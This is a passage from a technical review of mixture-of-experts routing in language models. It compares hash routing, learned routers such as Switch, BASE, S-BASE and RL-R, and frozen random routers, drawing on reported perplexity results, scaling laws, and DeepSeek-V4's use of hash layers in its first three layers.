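This makes the oracle a very loose upper bound on what the choice of expert could contribute. When a model writes text, the next token doesn't exist yet, so a real router can use only the text so far. The rest of the model already has that text, so the router can't supply the missing information, however good it is. The gap between 23.16 and 1.97 is therefore very weak evidence of how much a better router would help.

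A predicted next token can replace the actual one for routing. When the dense model supplied the predictions, perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than the dense model's own 24.90. Roller and colleagues attribute the failure to bias in the predictions. If the dense model guesses "flooded" but the next word is "collapsed", the expert assigned to "flooded", expert 3, still runs and makes the prediction worse by raising the probabilities of its own 125 tokens. The expert's token list is only as reliable as the guess, which is based on the same text the model is already processing.

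The lack of new information can't be the whole explanation, because the current token adds none either and hashing on it works well. One possible difference is load, since a model's most likely guess is often a very common word and a few experts may therefore have received much of the text. Hashing on the prediction also sends many different current words to the same expert, which loses the narrow vocabulary that makes its task easier.

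### Using several tables

With a single table and 32 experts, about 250 tokens use exactly the same expert parameters. Roller and colleagues reduced this overlap with MultiHash, which cuts the two matrices of every expert into N segments and uses N independent tables to select them:

v = relu([A₁(h), …, A_N(h)])

y = [B₁(v), …, B_N(v)]

Table m selects an expert, and Aₘ and Bₘ are the mth segments of that expert's first and second matrices. Square brackets join vectors end to end, and relu replaces negative entries with zero. With N = 4, each segment of the first matrix produces 1,024 of the 4,096 intermediate entries, and each segment of the second uses all 4,096 to produce a quarter of the output. The layer's total parameter count is unchanged.

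Two tables with 32 experts each allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, so about eight tokens share each combination on average. Four tables allow over a million, so almost every token in the vocabulary gets a unique combination, even though it shares each segment with about 250 tokens.

| Number of tables | Perplexity with 16 experts | Perplexity with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.01 | 23.58 |
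| 2 | 23.88 | 23.48 |
| 4 | 23.73 | 23.38 |
| 8 | 23.83 | 23.28 |

Roller and colleagues describe the improvement from adding tables as steady. This is true with 32 experts, where each increase in the number of tables brought an improvement of about 0.1, even though most of the benefit should come early because four tables already distinguish nearly all the tokens. With 16 experts, eight tables did worse than four.

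In *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in larger models. They cut experts with 4,096 intermediate entries into smaller blocks and assigned each token a random set of blocks with the same total size. Perplexity fell from 15.75 with whole experts to 15.35 with blocks of a single entry. They too attribute the improvement to the larger number of combinations, but point out that blocks this small are impractical because of the extra communication between machines.

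The same principle applies across layers. In the model with 16 experts in each of five layers, using a different table in each layer instead of one shared table lowered perplexity from 23.74 to 23.21. With a shared table, about 500 tokens go through the same five experts, whereas different tables again allow over a million possible routes. The shared-table model did worse than a model with a single layer of 32 experts, which had little more than half as many parameters. A shared fixed table would be the easiest to interpret, but it wastes much of what the extra layers could contribute.

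### The effect of the vocabulary

Hashing depends on how the tokenizer divides text. Roller and colleagues tested this on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with just over 100 million tokens, using small models with 16 experts in one layer. They trained one set of models with the 8,008-token vocabulary from the Reddit experiments and another with the dataset's own 267,739-token vocabulary. The perplexities are comparable only within a row.

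| Vocabulary | Dense | Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,008 tokens | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| 267,739 tokens | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

Hashing slightly outperforms Switch with the small vocabulary but trails it by a wider margin with the large one, achieving a little over half of Switch's improvement over the dense model. Since the articles are the same in both cases, Roller and colleagues conclude that the smaller vocabulary produces a hash that is easier to learn from. They connect this to the poor result for pairs of tokens, which also had a very large number of entries.

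Rare words are a plausible explanation. In the large vocabulary, the average word occurs about 400 times in the dataset, and most words occur much less often because a few common ones make up much of the text. A random table sends a rare word to an expert that has few examples of it and mostly processes unrelated words. A router that reads the hidden state can send the rare word to an expert that already handles common words used in similar ways. The small vocabulary avoids much of the problem by building rare words out of common pieces.

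On this explanation, the number of examples per token matters more than vocabulary size. The web text results are consistent with this. That vocabulary had 51,200 tokens, but the dataset was about a thousand times larger than Wikitext-103, and hashing did better by 0.42. But none of these experiments varied vocabulary size and the amount of text separately, so this remains a guess.

### Whether the learned routers of 2021 were weak

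Roller and colleagues concluded that perhaps "none of the current approaches are routing particularly well" and recommended more research on learned routers, with hashing as the baseline to beat.

The paper's best evidence comes from Token Switch, a hybrid in which a Switch router uses a separate learned vector for each token ID instead of the hidden state. By the end of training, the router amounts to a learned table that maps token IDs to experts.

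| Experts | Switch | Token Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23.65 | 23.43 | 23.16 |
| 128 | 23.52 | 23.26 | 22.89 |

Routing on the token instead of the hidden state closed a little under half of the gap between Switch and hashing. The remaining gap is more damaging to learned routing, because training could have produced a table as good as the hash table but either settled on a worse one or took too long to reach a good one. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since Token Switch keeps Switch's balance loss and the hash layer has none, but it suggests that the problem was in how the router learned as well as in its input.

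Switch and BASE also run only one expert per token, which did worse than the trend in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Beating them therefore doesn't show that hashing would beat a learned router with several active experts.

Later comparisons by other groups found smaller differences. Dai and colleagues trained models with 32 experts, and validation perplexity was 19.63 for hashing, 19.79 for Switch and 20.04 for BASE. On the test data, Switch was slightly better than hashing (19.20 versus 19.25). In a larger version with over three billion expert parameters, hashing and BASE were nearly tied on validation, at 16.37 and 16.36, and Switch was behind at 16.62. Hashing's lead over BASE, which Roller and colleagues saw at 4.5 billion parameters, did not reappear.

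Liu and colleagues found that Switch did better than hashing on held-out text from the training sources (16.00 against 16.26, where lower is better) but worse on the Pile, a mixture of 22 other sources (16.45 against 15.75). The learned router may have adapted to the training sources in a way that did not carry over to other text, though one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

They also tested their own learned rule, Avg-K, which has no separate router matrix. It averages the columns of each expert's first matrix and compares the hidden state with that average, so the expert's own parameters determine which tokens it receives. On the Pile, Avg-K scored 14.80, much better than both Switch and hashing. Part of that lead comes from using blocks of 64 intermediate entries instead of whole experts. With whole experts, Avg-K scored 16.44, which was 0.69 worse than hashing. But even with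 the smallest blocks, hashing reached only 15.35, more than half a point worse than Avg-K, which needed less than 1% more computation. This supports the view that learned routing had room to improve, at least when the experts are small.

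## Hash routing and learned routing at larger scale

Most of the comparisons so far use only a few models each. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, by Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind, covers 168 models and was the largest controlled comparison of routing methods at the time. Clark's group trained dense models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They also trained versions of every model with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, using each of three routers. The largest had about 200 billion parameters in total.

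In every other layer, a set of experts replaced the feed-forward network, and each expert was as large as that network. Each token went through one expert, so a sparse model did almost the same computation as the dense model it was based on. All the models were trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of size, which later became the main objection to the results.

### The three routers

S-BASE is a faster version of the BASE router. BASE divides tokens equally among experts using an exact method that has to run on a CPU, which slows down models with many routed layers. S-BASE instead uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from a table of scores with a row for each token and a column for each expert. It repeatedly rescales the rows so that each token's probabilities add up to one, then the columns so that every expert has the same total.

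Suppose the router scores expert 1 above expert 2 for four tokens, by margins of 1.9, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Without balancing, all four go to expert 1. The rescaling has the same effect as subtracting 1.0 from every margin, so the two tokens with the smallest margins move to expert 2. The balance is only approximate in general, but the method takes 1% to 3% more time than Switch.

With balancing, whether "bank" gets its preferred expert depends on which other tokens would otherwise go to the same one, and some of those may come later in the text. Larger models were unstable until Clark and colleagues shuffled tokens between machines before balancing. They suspect that the assignments had been giving the models information about later words, which would be a weak form of the leak in Roller and colleagues' oracle.

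RL-R trains its router by reinforcement learning. The reward for choosing an expert depends on the probability that the model then gives to the correct next token. A small extra network estimates the expected reward, and training makes a choice more likely if its reward exceeds the estimate. This trains the selection of experts directly, which ordinary gradients can't do. But the training signal is noisy, and RL-R was sensitive to its settings. In tests with 512 experts, the best RL-R models beat hashing, while badly tuned ones did worse.

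HASH sends each token to the expert whose number is the token ID modulo the number of experts. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, numbered roughly from most to least frequent, so the most common tokens go to different experts.

### The fitted law

Clark and colleagues fitted one formula to the results for each router:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + s) + 1/E_max, with 1/s = 1/E_start − 1/E_max

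L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters in the dense model, and E is the number of experts. Logarithms are to base 10.

The coefficient a is negative because larger models have lower loss, and b is negative because more experts also lower it. The constant d sets the overall level. The interaction coefficient c is positive, which means adding experts helps less as the model grows. Leaving out the interaction raised the prediction error for hashing by half, from 0.0060 to 0.0090 on held-out models.

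Ê is an adjusted count of experts that rises from E_start for a dense model toward a ceiling of E_max. When E_start is high, the first few experts contribute little. Going from a dense model to two experts multiplies Ê by 1.53 for S-BASE but only by 1.23 for hashing.

| Router | a | b | c | d | E_start | E_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | −0.082 | −0.108 | 0.009 | 1.104 | 1.847 | 314 |
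| RL-R | −0.083 | −0.126 | 0.012 | 1.111 | 1.880 | 470 |
| HASH | −0.087 | −0.136 | 0.012 | 1.157 | 4.175 | 478 |

At model size N, the benefit of more experts depends on b + c log N. This expression reaches zero at what Clark and colleagues call the cutoff, the size beyond which the law predicts no benefit from experts. They estimate the cutoff at 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for hashing.

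The rounded values in the table don't reproduce these cutoffs. For hashing they give about 215 billion, because a small change in c matters a lot when multiplied by log N. The following example uses c = 0.01246, which agrees with both the published b and the published cutoff.

In a model with 64 hash experts, Ê rises from 4.175 to 58.9, which increases its logarithm by 1.150. With 100 million parameters, log N is 8 and b + c log N is −0.136 + 0.0997 = −0.0363. The logarithm of the loss therefore changes by −0.0363 × 1.150 = −0.042, a 9.2% fall in the loss. With a billion parameters, log N is 9, b + c log N is −0.0239, and the loss falls by only 6.1%.

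### How far hashing falls behind

The same calculation for the other routers and other numbers of experts gives these reductions in loss, relative to a dense model:

| Model size and experts | S-BASE | RL-R | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million, 8 experts | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 million, 64 experts | 11.4% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| 100 million, 512 experts | 15.4% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| 1 billion, 8 experts | 4.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
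| 1 billion, 64 experts | 8.6% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| 1 billion, 512 experts | 11.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

Hashing comes last in every row, but it still achieves most of the improvement, except in the billion-parameter model with 8 experts, where it achieves a little over half. With 64 experts, its loss is about 0.06 higher than S-BASE's at both sizes. That difference is small but unlikely to be chance, since repeated runs of a 130-million-parameter model differed by no more than 0.01.

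Hashing achieves a smaller share of S-BASE's improvement as models grow. With 64 experts, the share is about 80% at 100 million parameters and 70% at a billion. Simpler fits to each model size separately show a similar trend. In these fits, the benefit from multiplying the number of experts is 11% smaller with hashing than with S-BASE in the 15-million-parameter model and 21% smaller in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

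Adding experts has the opposite effect. At a billion parameters, hashing achieves 56% of S-BASE's improvement with 8 experts and 79% with 512. Roller and colleagues saw the same trend and explained that the exact grouping of tokens matters less with many experts, which would fit here too. Clark and colleagues suggest that interference from the balance loss might reduce the benefit of the first few experts. This can't explain the result for hashing, which has the highest E_start but no balance loss.

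The training software may have put hashing at a disadvantage. During training, when an expert received more than twice the average load, the excess tokens skipped that layer. A hash table can't move a very common word to a less busy expert, and its load becomes less even as the number of experts grows. The models skipped no tokens during evaluation, but hash experts may have missed more of their training examples than S-BASE experts.

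Results on other text were less consistent. S-BASE tended to lead in larger models, but the ranking of RL-R and hashing changed from one test to another. The benefit of adding experts also varied: a 110-million-parameter model with 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the validation text, 535 million on the Pile, and 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

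### One routed layer or many

Roller and colleagues found that hashing beat learned routers, and Clark and colleagues found the reverse. The number of routed layers seems to explain much of the difference. When Clark's group put experts in only one layer, as in most of the earlier hash experiments, hashing matched or slightly beat the learned router S-BASE. As they added routed layers, S-BASE kept improving while hashing levelled off.

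When S-BASE chose an expert only once, at the first routed layer, and reused that choice in all later ones, its advantage over hashing largely disappeared. So the benefit of the learned router came mainly from choosing again at each layer, where it could use the information about context that the model had computed so far, while the hash rule uses only the token ID at every layer.

In Clark's experiments, giving each layer a different hash table did not help. This contradicts Roller and colleagues, who got a clear improvement from different tables in a model with five routed layers. The reason isn't clear, but the models differed in size, training text and number of routed layers. Clark's result suggests that hashing lacks information about context, and that more varied routes can't make up for that lack.

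### The cutoff and the fixed token count

The predicted cutoffs were discouraging for sparse models in general. Clark and colleagues recommended experts for models up to 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size they had studied systematically, and warned that the cutoffs depended heavily on the amount of training text. Training on 130 billion tokens provides 100 tokens per parameter for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but fewer than two for an 83-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter.

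Clark's group had some evidence that longer training favours experts. When they trained 15-million-parameter hash models on about four times as much text, the loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts. They also trained one RL-R model with 7 billion parameters and 64 experts, which did much better than a dense model of the same size. Its training settings were different, so it doesn't test the law precisely, but a change of just 0.01 in b would have put the cutoff at about 9 billion parameters.

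Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, dispute the cutoff. They trained over 100 models of various sizes on 16 to 130 billion tokens of text and fitted a scaling law that includes the amount of text. They also made the experts smaller and ran more of them per token. They estimate that a sparse model trained with the best settings on 10²⁰ arithmetic operations matches a dense model trained on 20 times as many, and that this factor rises to 40 at 10²⁵ operations.

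They attribute the earlier result to the fixed amount of training text. If models grow but the amount of text doesn't, both sparse and dense models end up badly undertrained, and at some size the dense ones become better. This is plausible, but their fitted equations don't predict that crossover at 130 billion tokens. The part of the loss due to limited data is 30.8/D^0.147 for sparse models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones, where D is the number of tokens. At 130 billion tokens, these are 0.72 and 1.04. The part due to limited size is lower for dense models at large sizes, but never by more than 0.05. According to these equations, sparse models therefore have lower loss at every size, even with Clark's 130 billion tokens.

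The fixed token count is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate Clark's law to 83 billion parameters, but it may not fully explain why the two laws disagree. Both laws are extrapolated far beyond the models used to fit them, and the largest model in the later study had only 3.7 billion parameters in total.

Other results support the more optimistic view. Li and colleagues found that adding experts kept lowering the loss up to the largest ratio they tried, 128 times as many expert parameters as each token used. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes later scaling laws in which sparse models can beat dense ones even with the same total number of parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites experiments beyond 50 billion parameters in which sparse models matched or beat dense ones using no more computation per token.

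These results restore the case for experts in large models but provide little evidence about hashing, because Krajewski and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used learned routers. Longer training might help hash experts catch up by giving them more examples of rare words, or it might help a learned router make better use of context.

### Hash layers in DeepSeek-V4

In 2026, DeepSeek used hash routing in two models far larger than any in these experiments. *DeepSeek-V4* gives their configurations:

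| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers with hash routing | first 3 | first 3 |
| Layers with a learned router | remaining 40 | remaining 58 |
| Experts per layer to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Of these, active per token | 6 | 6 |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |

The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 were dense, according to the web guide *DeepSeek V4*. *dsv4 annotated paper walkthrough* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that nearly all recent mixture-of-experts models keep the first one to three layers dense. DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, has experts in every layer.

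Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used implementation of the model, confirms that the hash layers select experts with a frozen table and weight them with a learned gate. This design is more flexible than the HASH router that Clark and colleagues tested, which ran a single expert per token. V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the table spreads them evenly, each expert in V4-Flash handles about 3,000. There are over 300 billion ways to choose six experts out of 256, so a randomly filled table would almost certainly give every token its own combination. Roller and colleagues used several tables at once for the same purpose, which usually lowered perplexity.

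DeepSeek says that a predefined hash function determines the experts, but its description of the layer doesn't specify the function. Programmers who adapt the model therefore rely on the table in the released files. When one program built a new model from scratch, it filled the table with a placeholder that gave every token the same six experts in a different order. A proposed code change on GitCode, a Chinese site for sharing software, assigns experts in rotation instead. According to the proposal, this placeholder is only meant to make a new model run.

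### What DeepSeek's choice is evidence for

DeepSeek's use of hash layers in V4 shows that they are compatible with a strong modern model trained on about 250 times as much text as Clark's, but not that they improved the model. DeepSeek's accounts of the architecture and pre-training don't compare V4 with an otherwise identical model that has dense layers or learned routers in place of the hash layers.

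Comparing V4 with earlier models can't settle the matter either. The V4-Flash base model outperforms that of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests, with about a third of the active parameters. But DeepSeek also changed the attention layers, the connections between layers, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and the training text, and any of these changes could explain the improvement.

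DeepSeek replaced dense layers with hash layers but kept learned routers in over 90% of the layers. This suggests that it saw hashing as a good way to put experts in the first few layers, not as a general substitute for a learned router. This fits the finding that hashing competes well when a model has one routed layer but falls behind when it has many.

A likely reason is that early hidden states still carry mostly token identity. Before the first feed-forward network, only one attention layer has added context to the token's embedding. In V4-Flash, attention in the first two layers also covers only the most recent 128 tokens. A learned router at this depth would have little information besides the token's identity, so a table that uses only that identity loses little. The argument is weaker for the third layer, where the hidden states contain more context.

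Learned routers also seem to have particular trouble in early layers, as in the partial collapse that Mohamud and colleagues saw. Clark and colleagues attributed disappointing results in models with few routed layers to the poor behaviour of the first routed layer. A fixed table avoids the problem, though DeepSeek doesn't give either of these as its reason. One could test this directly by training the same model with dense, hash and learned layers in the first three positions, then moving the hash layers deeper to see when the table starts to hurt performance.

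At least one other design, the *V4 Nano 36B A4B* specification published on Hugging Face, copies the arrangement. Its first three layers use hash routing and the other 26 use a learned router. Each layer has 80 experts, two of which are active per token. The specification is a plan for future training experiments, so it provides no evidence yet about quality.

DeepSeek's Engram applies a similar idea to short sequences of tokens, hashing each one to select which parameters to use. MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, includes Engram and a hash mapping for such sequences in its DeepSeek code.

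## Routers left untrained or frozen partway

The performance of hash routing levels off when many layers have experts, apparently because the routing doesn't use context. A frozen random router is also untrained, but its input is the hidden state, which carries context. If it performs as well as a learned router in models with experts in every layer, then training the router matters less than giving it context.

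### Frozen and redrawn routers in a small GPT-2

In an early controlled test, Fan and colleagues gave every layer of the small GPT-2 architecture four experts, with two active per token. They trained each model on about 6 billion tokens, either from Wikipedia in four languages or from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages.

| Model | Active parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
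|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 182 million | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Frozen random router | 182 million | 9.810 | 22.687 |
| Redrawn random router | 182 million | 11.752 | 26.879 |
| Dense, standard size | 124 million | 11.815 | 26.195 |
| Dense, same computation | 182 million | 10.831 | 24.387 |
| Dense, same total parameters | 295 million | 10.071 | 22.700 |

The frozen router did slightly better than the learned one on Wikipedia and slightly worse on OpenWebText. Each figure is an average over the last 100 iterations of a single run, because the group lacked the resources to repeat runs. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't show how much a second run would differ, so the two routers are best regarded as tied.

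With either router, the sparse model clearly beat the compute-matched dense model and slightly beat a dense model with the same total parameters, so the tie between the routers isn't due to the experts being useless.

Redrawing the router's weights at every iteration removed all of that benefit. The resulting model performed about as well as the standard dense model, which has one feed-forward network per layer, even though it had extra experts and ran two of them on each token.

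Fan's group repeated the test with routers that chose experts for a whole sequence at a time. The frozen router beat the learned one on both datasets (10.601 against 10.666, and 24.590 against 24.980), and redrawing was again much worse. But on OpenWebText, neither router beat the compute-matched dense model with sequence-level routing.

Choosing two experts out of four is an easy case for an untrained router. If the load is even, each expert processes half of all tokens, so it gets plenty of training and can't become very specialized anyway.

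### More experts and repeated runs

Mohamud and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with eight experts per layer. On WikiText, the frozen random router reached a perplexity of 27.0, close to the learned router's 26.7. Self-Routing reached 27.4, and redrawn routing did far worse.

The ranking of the three stable methods depends on the test. On LAMBADA, Self-Routing had the lowest perplexity at 18.9, followed by the learned router at 19.3 and the frozen one at 20.1. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a situation continues, all three got between 38.5% and 39.0% right. Redrawn routing was the worst of the four methods on all five tests.

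The small differences on WikiText are probably noise. When Mohamud and colleagues trained the learned and Self-Routing models three times each, on less text, WikiText perplexity varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, twice the gap between the learned and frozen routers. Using eight randomly chosen entries for Self-Routing instead of the last eight also lowered its perplexity from 27.4 to 26.5, slightly below the learned router's.

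Loss on held-out training text is a steadier measure. Averaged over the three runs, it differed negligibly between the learned router (2.7109) and Self-Routing (2.7118). Another set of repeated runs compared Self-Routing with a frozen random router in a small LLaMA-style model that had 135 million parameters before experts were added. The loss was 2.838 with Self-Routing and 2.850 with the frozen router. This difference is about four times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably real, but it lowers perplexity by only 1.2%. The group did not repeat the direct comparison between learned and frozen routers.

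In the largest models, which had 2 billion total parameters, Self-Routing again nearly matched the learned router, with a loss of 2.785 against 2.782. On image classification, the dense model did as well as either sparse model, so that test can't show which router makes better use of experts.

One choice in these experiments favoured the untrained methods. The main comparisons had no balance loss, which most learned routers use. Mohamud and colleagues tested its effect in single runs of the 135-million model with eight experts:

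| Router | Loss without a balance loss | Loss with a balance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.842 | 2.821 |
| Self-Routing | 2.838 | 2.833 |

The balance loss helped the learned router much more than Self-Routing, which already spreads tokens fairly evenly. With it, the learned router leads by about 0.011, or 1.1% in perplexity. This doesn't undermine Fan's result, because that group found almost no difference between sequence-level models trained with and without a balance loss. But when a router is reported to be no worse than a learned one, the learned router was sometimes trained without the balance loss it would usually have.

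### Untrained routers that lost to a dense model

Ternovtsii and Bilak got less favourable results. They trained models with 1,024 experts per layer, 12 of them active, for about 14 passes over WikiText-103. Each expert is a single neuron. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with one vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another vector.

Most of their models use a cosine router. It reduces the hidden state from 1,024 dimensions to 64, then scores each expert by the cosine of the angle between the reduced state and that expert's vector. The score is highest when the two point in the same direction.

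| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 32.76 |
| Learned cosine router, 341 numbers | 33.14 |
| Best learned cosine router, 64 numbers | 33.93 |
| Dense, same computation | 34.49 |
| Frozen random router | 35.03 |
| Hash by position | 36.04 |

Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the results for the two untrained rules as "graceful degradation", since their perplexities were only 1.1 and 2.1 points above that of the best 64-number cosine router. But the cosine router was only 0.56 points better than the dense model, which has no experts, so both untrained routers did worse than the dense model.

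The position hash is a poor proxy for hash routing in general. It also did no better than a dense model in Roller and colleagues' experiments, while hashing by token ID worked well. We therefore can't infer from the result of 36.04 how a token-ID hash would have done here.

The frozen router's result deserves more attention, but it comes from one run. Repeated runs of the best cosine design had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the 0.54-point gap to the dense model is suggestive but not conclusive. The frozen router was also a version of the cosine router, and the study did not test a frozen version of the more successful linear router.

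Learned cosine routers didn't reliably beat the dense model either. Across five designs and 15 runs, their perplexities ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, and the dense model's perplexity fell within that range. Most of the linear router's lead over the cosine router came from having more parameters. Two-thirds of the gap disappeared when the cosine router used 341 numbers instead of 64, which gave it about as many parameters as the linear router. In these models, how much information the router could use mattered more than the exact scoring method.

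### Why a frozen router can work

The usual explanation for the success of frozen routers is that the rest of the model adapts to them. The argument has four steps:

1. A frozen router gives similar hidden states similar scores, so it usually sends them to the same experts.
2. Each expert therefore receives a fairly consistent set of inputs, and training can fit the expert to whatever that set happens to be.
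3. The layers below the router can also learn to produce hidden states that the router sends to a useful expert.
4. Together, these two kinds of adaptation do most of what training the router would have done.

A little algebra shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose a trained router would use the matrix W, and the model instead has a frozen random matrix R. The layers below can get the trained router's scores out of R by adding a correction d to the hidden state h:

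(h + d)R = hW

With eight experts and a hidden state of 768 entries, dR = hW − hR is a system of eight equations with 768 unknowns. Random columns are almost never linearly dependent, so there is almost always a solution, d = (hW − hR)(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ. It changes the hidden state in only eight directions, leaving the other 760 available for other information.

Self-Routing removes the separate router, but the layers below can learn to do the routing instead, and its design makes this especially simple. Its scores are entries of the hidden state, so the layer below only has to write the right values there. The final matrix of that layer has a column for each entry it writes, and the eight columns for the routing entries can serve as router weights.

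Even when a solution exists, training may not find it. The experts and later layers also use the hidden state, so a change that improves the routing may interfere with them. The layers below the router are also more constrained in Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, where 64 numbers determine the scores of 1,024 experts, so those layers can't set every score independently.

Single-neuron experts have much less room to adapt than large ones. An expert in a GPT-2-sized model has about 4.7 million parameters, some 6,000 times as many as its column in a linear router. A single-neuron expert has only twice as many parameters as its router column, and it can respond to only one direction in the hidden state. If it receives an awkward mixture of tokens, it can't use different neurons for different kinds of token. This may be why frozen routing worked so much better in the experiments with large experts,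 but the experiments also differ in the number of experts, the text and the type of router.

### Testing the adaptation argument

Redrawn routing is the simplest test. If the routing rule keeps changing, the experts and the layers below have nothing stable to adapt to, so the benefit should disappear, as it did in both Fan's and Mohamud's experiments. Fan's redrawn router still sent similar hidden states to the same experts within a single iteration, so grouping similar inputs isn't enough if the groups change between iterations.

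This supports the argument's reliance on stability, but it doesn't show which part of the model adapts. Hash routing offers some evidence, because nothing the layers below learn can change a token's ID. Its success in models with a single expert layer suggests that the experts themselves do much of the adapting. Training a token-ID hash and a frozen random router in otherwise identical models could measure what the layers below add, but none of the three groups made this comparison.

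Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, ran a more direct test in a related setting. The models have no experts, but a small gate chooses which earlier positions each token attends to. Like a router, the gate can be learned or random, and freezing the rest of the model shows what happens when it cannot adapt.

When the rest of a 31-million-parameter model was already trained and frozen, perplexity was 37.29 with a learned gate and 46.86 with a random one. When the model was trained with its gate from the start, the figures were 48.73 and 49.83, so the advantage of a learned gate shrank from 9.57 points to 1.10. Aquino-Michaels calls this "routing absorption" because the model adapts to the gate it has, which leaves less for a learned gate to improve.

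The figures from the small model don't fit that account very well. If adaptation compensated for a random gate, that gate should have done better with joint training, but it did worse, at 49.83 instead of 46.86. The gap between the random and learned gates shrank because the learned gate did much worse with joint training than without it. The two setups also differ in other ways, since one started from a finished dense model.

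Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a larger pretrained model with 28 layers, are more convincing. Aquino-Michaels put gates in all of the layers and let the attention weights adapt in none, two, four or eight of them:

| Layers that could adapt | Perplexity with learned gates | Perplexity with random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

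Here the random gates improve a great deal as more layers can adapt, while the learned gates stay at about 10, which is the pattern expected from the adaptation argument. A substantial gap remains even with eight adapting layers, and the study doesn't show whether it would close if all 28 could adapt.

In another of these experiments, which resembles redrawn routing, Aquino-Michaels drew a new random mask each time the small model ran during training. The finished model had a perplexity of 78.2 without any mask, compared with 37.3 for a model trained normally. Changing the mask on every run did not train the model to work well with any mask, or without one.

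The comparison with experts has limits. All positions in an attention layer share weights, so one change affects every position the gate might select, whereas each expert has its own weights and adapts only to its own tokens. Aquino-Michaels suggests that adaptation is strong because the model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gate. The paper puts the equivalent ratio for experts at 4 to 16, but by its own formula the ratio equals the expert's width, which is usually in the thousands. If the ratio matters, models with large experts should adapt to a frozen router much more easily than these attention models adapted to a frozen gate.

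### Adaptation takes time

A frozen router may reach nearly the same result as a learned one but take longer. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models to add two numbers modulo 113. Each model had four experts, one of them active, and saw 30% of all possible sums during training. In this task, models often memorize the training sums long before they can solve new ones.

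With a learned router, all five runs reached 99% accuracy on new sums within about 10,000 passes through the training data. With a frozen random router, four of the five reached it, after about 25,000 to 40,000 passes. The fifth was still no more accurate than random guessing when training stopped at 40,000. One failure in five could be bad luck, but the difference in speed probably isn't, because every frozen run was slower than every learned one.

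The difference may have little to do with choosing good experts. Dense models with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, solved the task faster than the models with a learned router. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that hard routing regularizes the model, meaning that it discourages memorization. They also found no speed advantage for learned routing when the experts used the three-matrix design.

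In a second task, the researchers looked more closely at how the rest of the model adapts. They trained the models to add 7 to three-digit numbers, then switched off the feed-forward part to see how much attention could do without it. The dense model got 12% of the digits right, compared with 44% for the model with a learned router and 49% for the one with a frozen router. The difference between the two routers is well within the variation between runs.

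So attention handled more of the task in the models with experts, whether or not the router had been trained. Part of the change came from the narrower feed-forward network for each token, since a dense model as narrow as one expert got 24%. This is direct evidence that other parts of a model adjust to a frozen division into experts, although it comes from a one-layer model on a very simple task.

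### When learning to route should help

Dikkala, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) argue instead for learned routing in *On the Benefits of Learning to Route in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. According to Mohamud and colleagues, they provide theoretical and experimental evidence that a trainable router can learn structured partitions of the inputs, and that this is a meaningful advantage over routing that doesn't depend on the data.

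Suppose a model has two experts and its inputs form two groups that need different treatment. A trained router can learn the boundary between the groups and give each group its own expert. An untrained router's random boundary will usually cut through both groups, so each expert has to learn both treatments from half the examples. If the router reads the raw inputs, there is no earlier layer that can move the groups to fit the boundary.

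A frozen router inside a deep model has an advantage, because the layers below it can move the groups. Its routing also depends on the data, unlike the routing that learned routers beat in Mohamud's summary. This may explain why Fan and colleagues can cite the same work as support for their finding that frozen and learned routers perform almost equally. On this view, learning to route should help most when the inputs have a clear structure and the model has little capacity or time to rearrange them. The slow runs on modular addition and the single-neuron experts both fit that description.

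### Whether the learned routers were simply weak

Another possible explanation for a tie between a learned and a frozen router is that the learned router is bad. Muqeeth and colleagues note that models with learned routing often do worse than models with fixed rules. They suspect the cause is the methods used to estimate gradients for the router's discrete choices.

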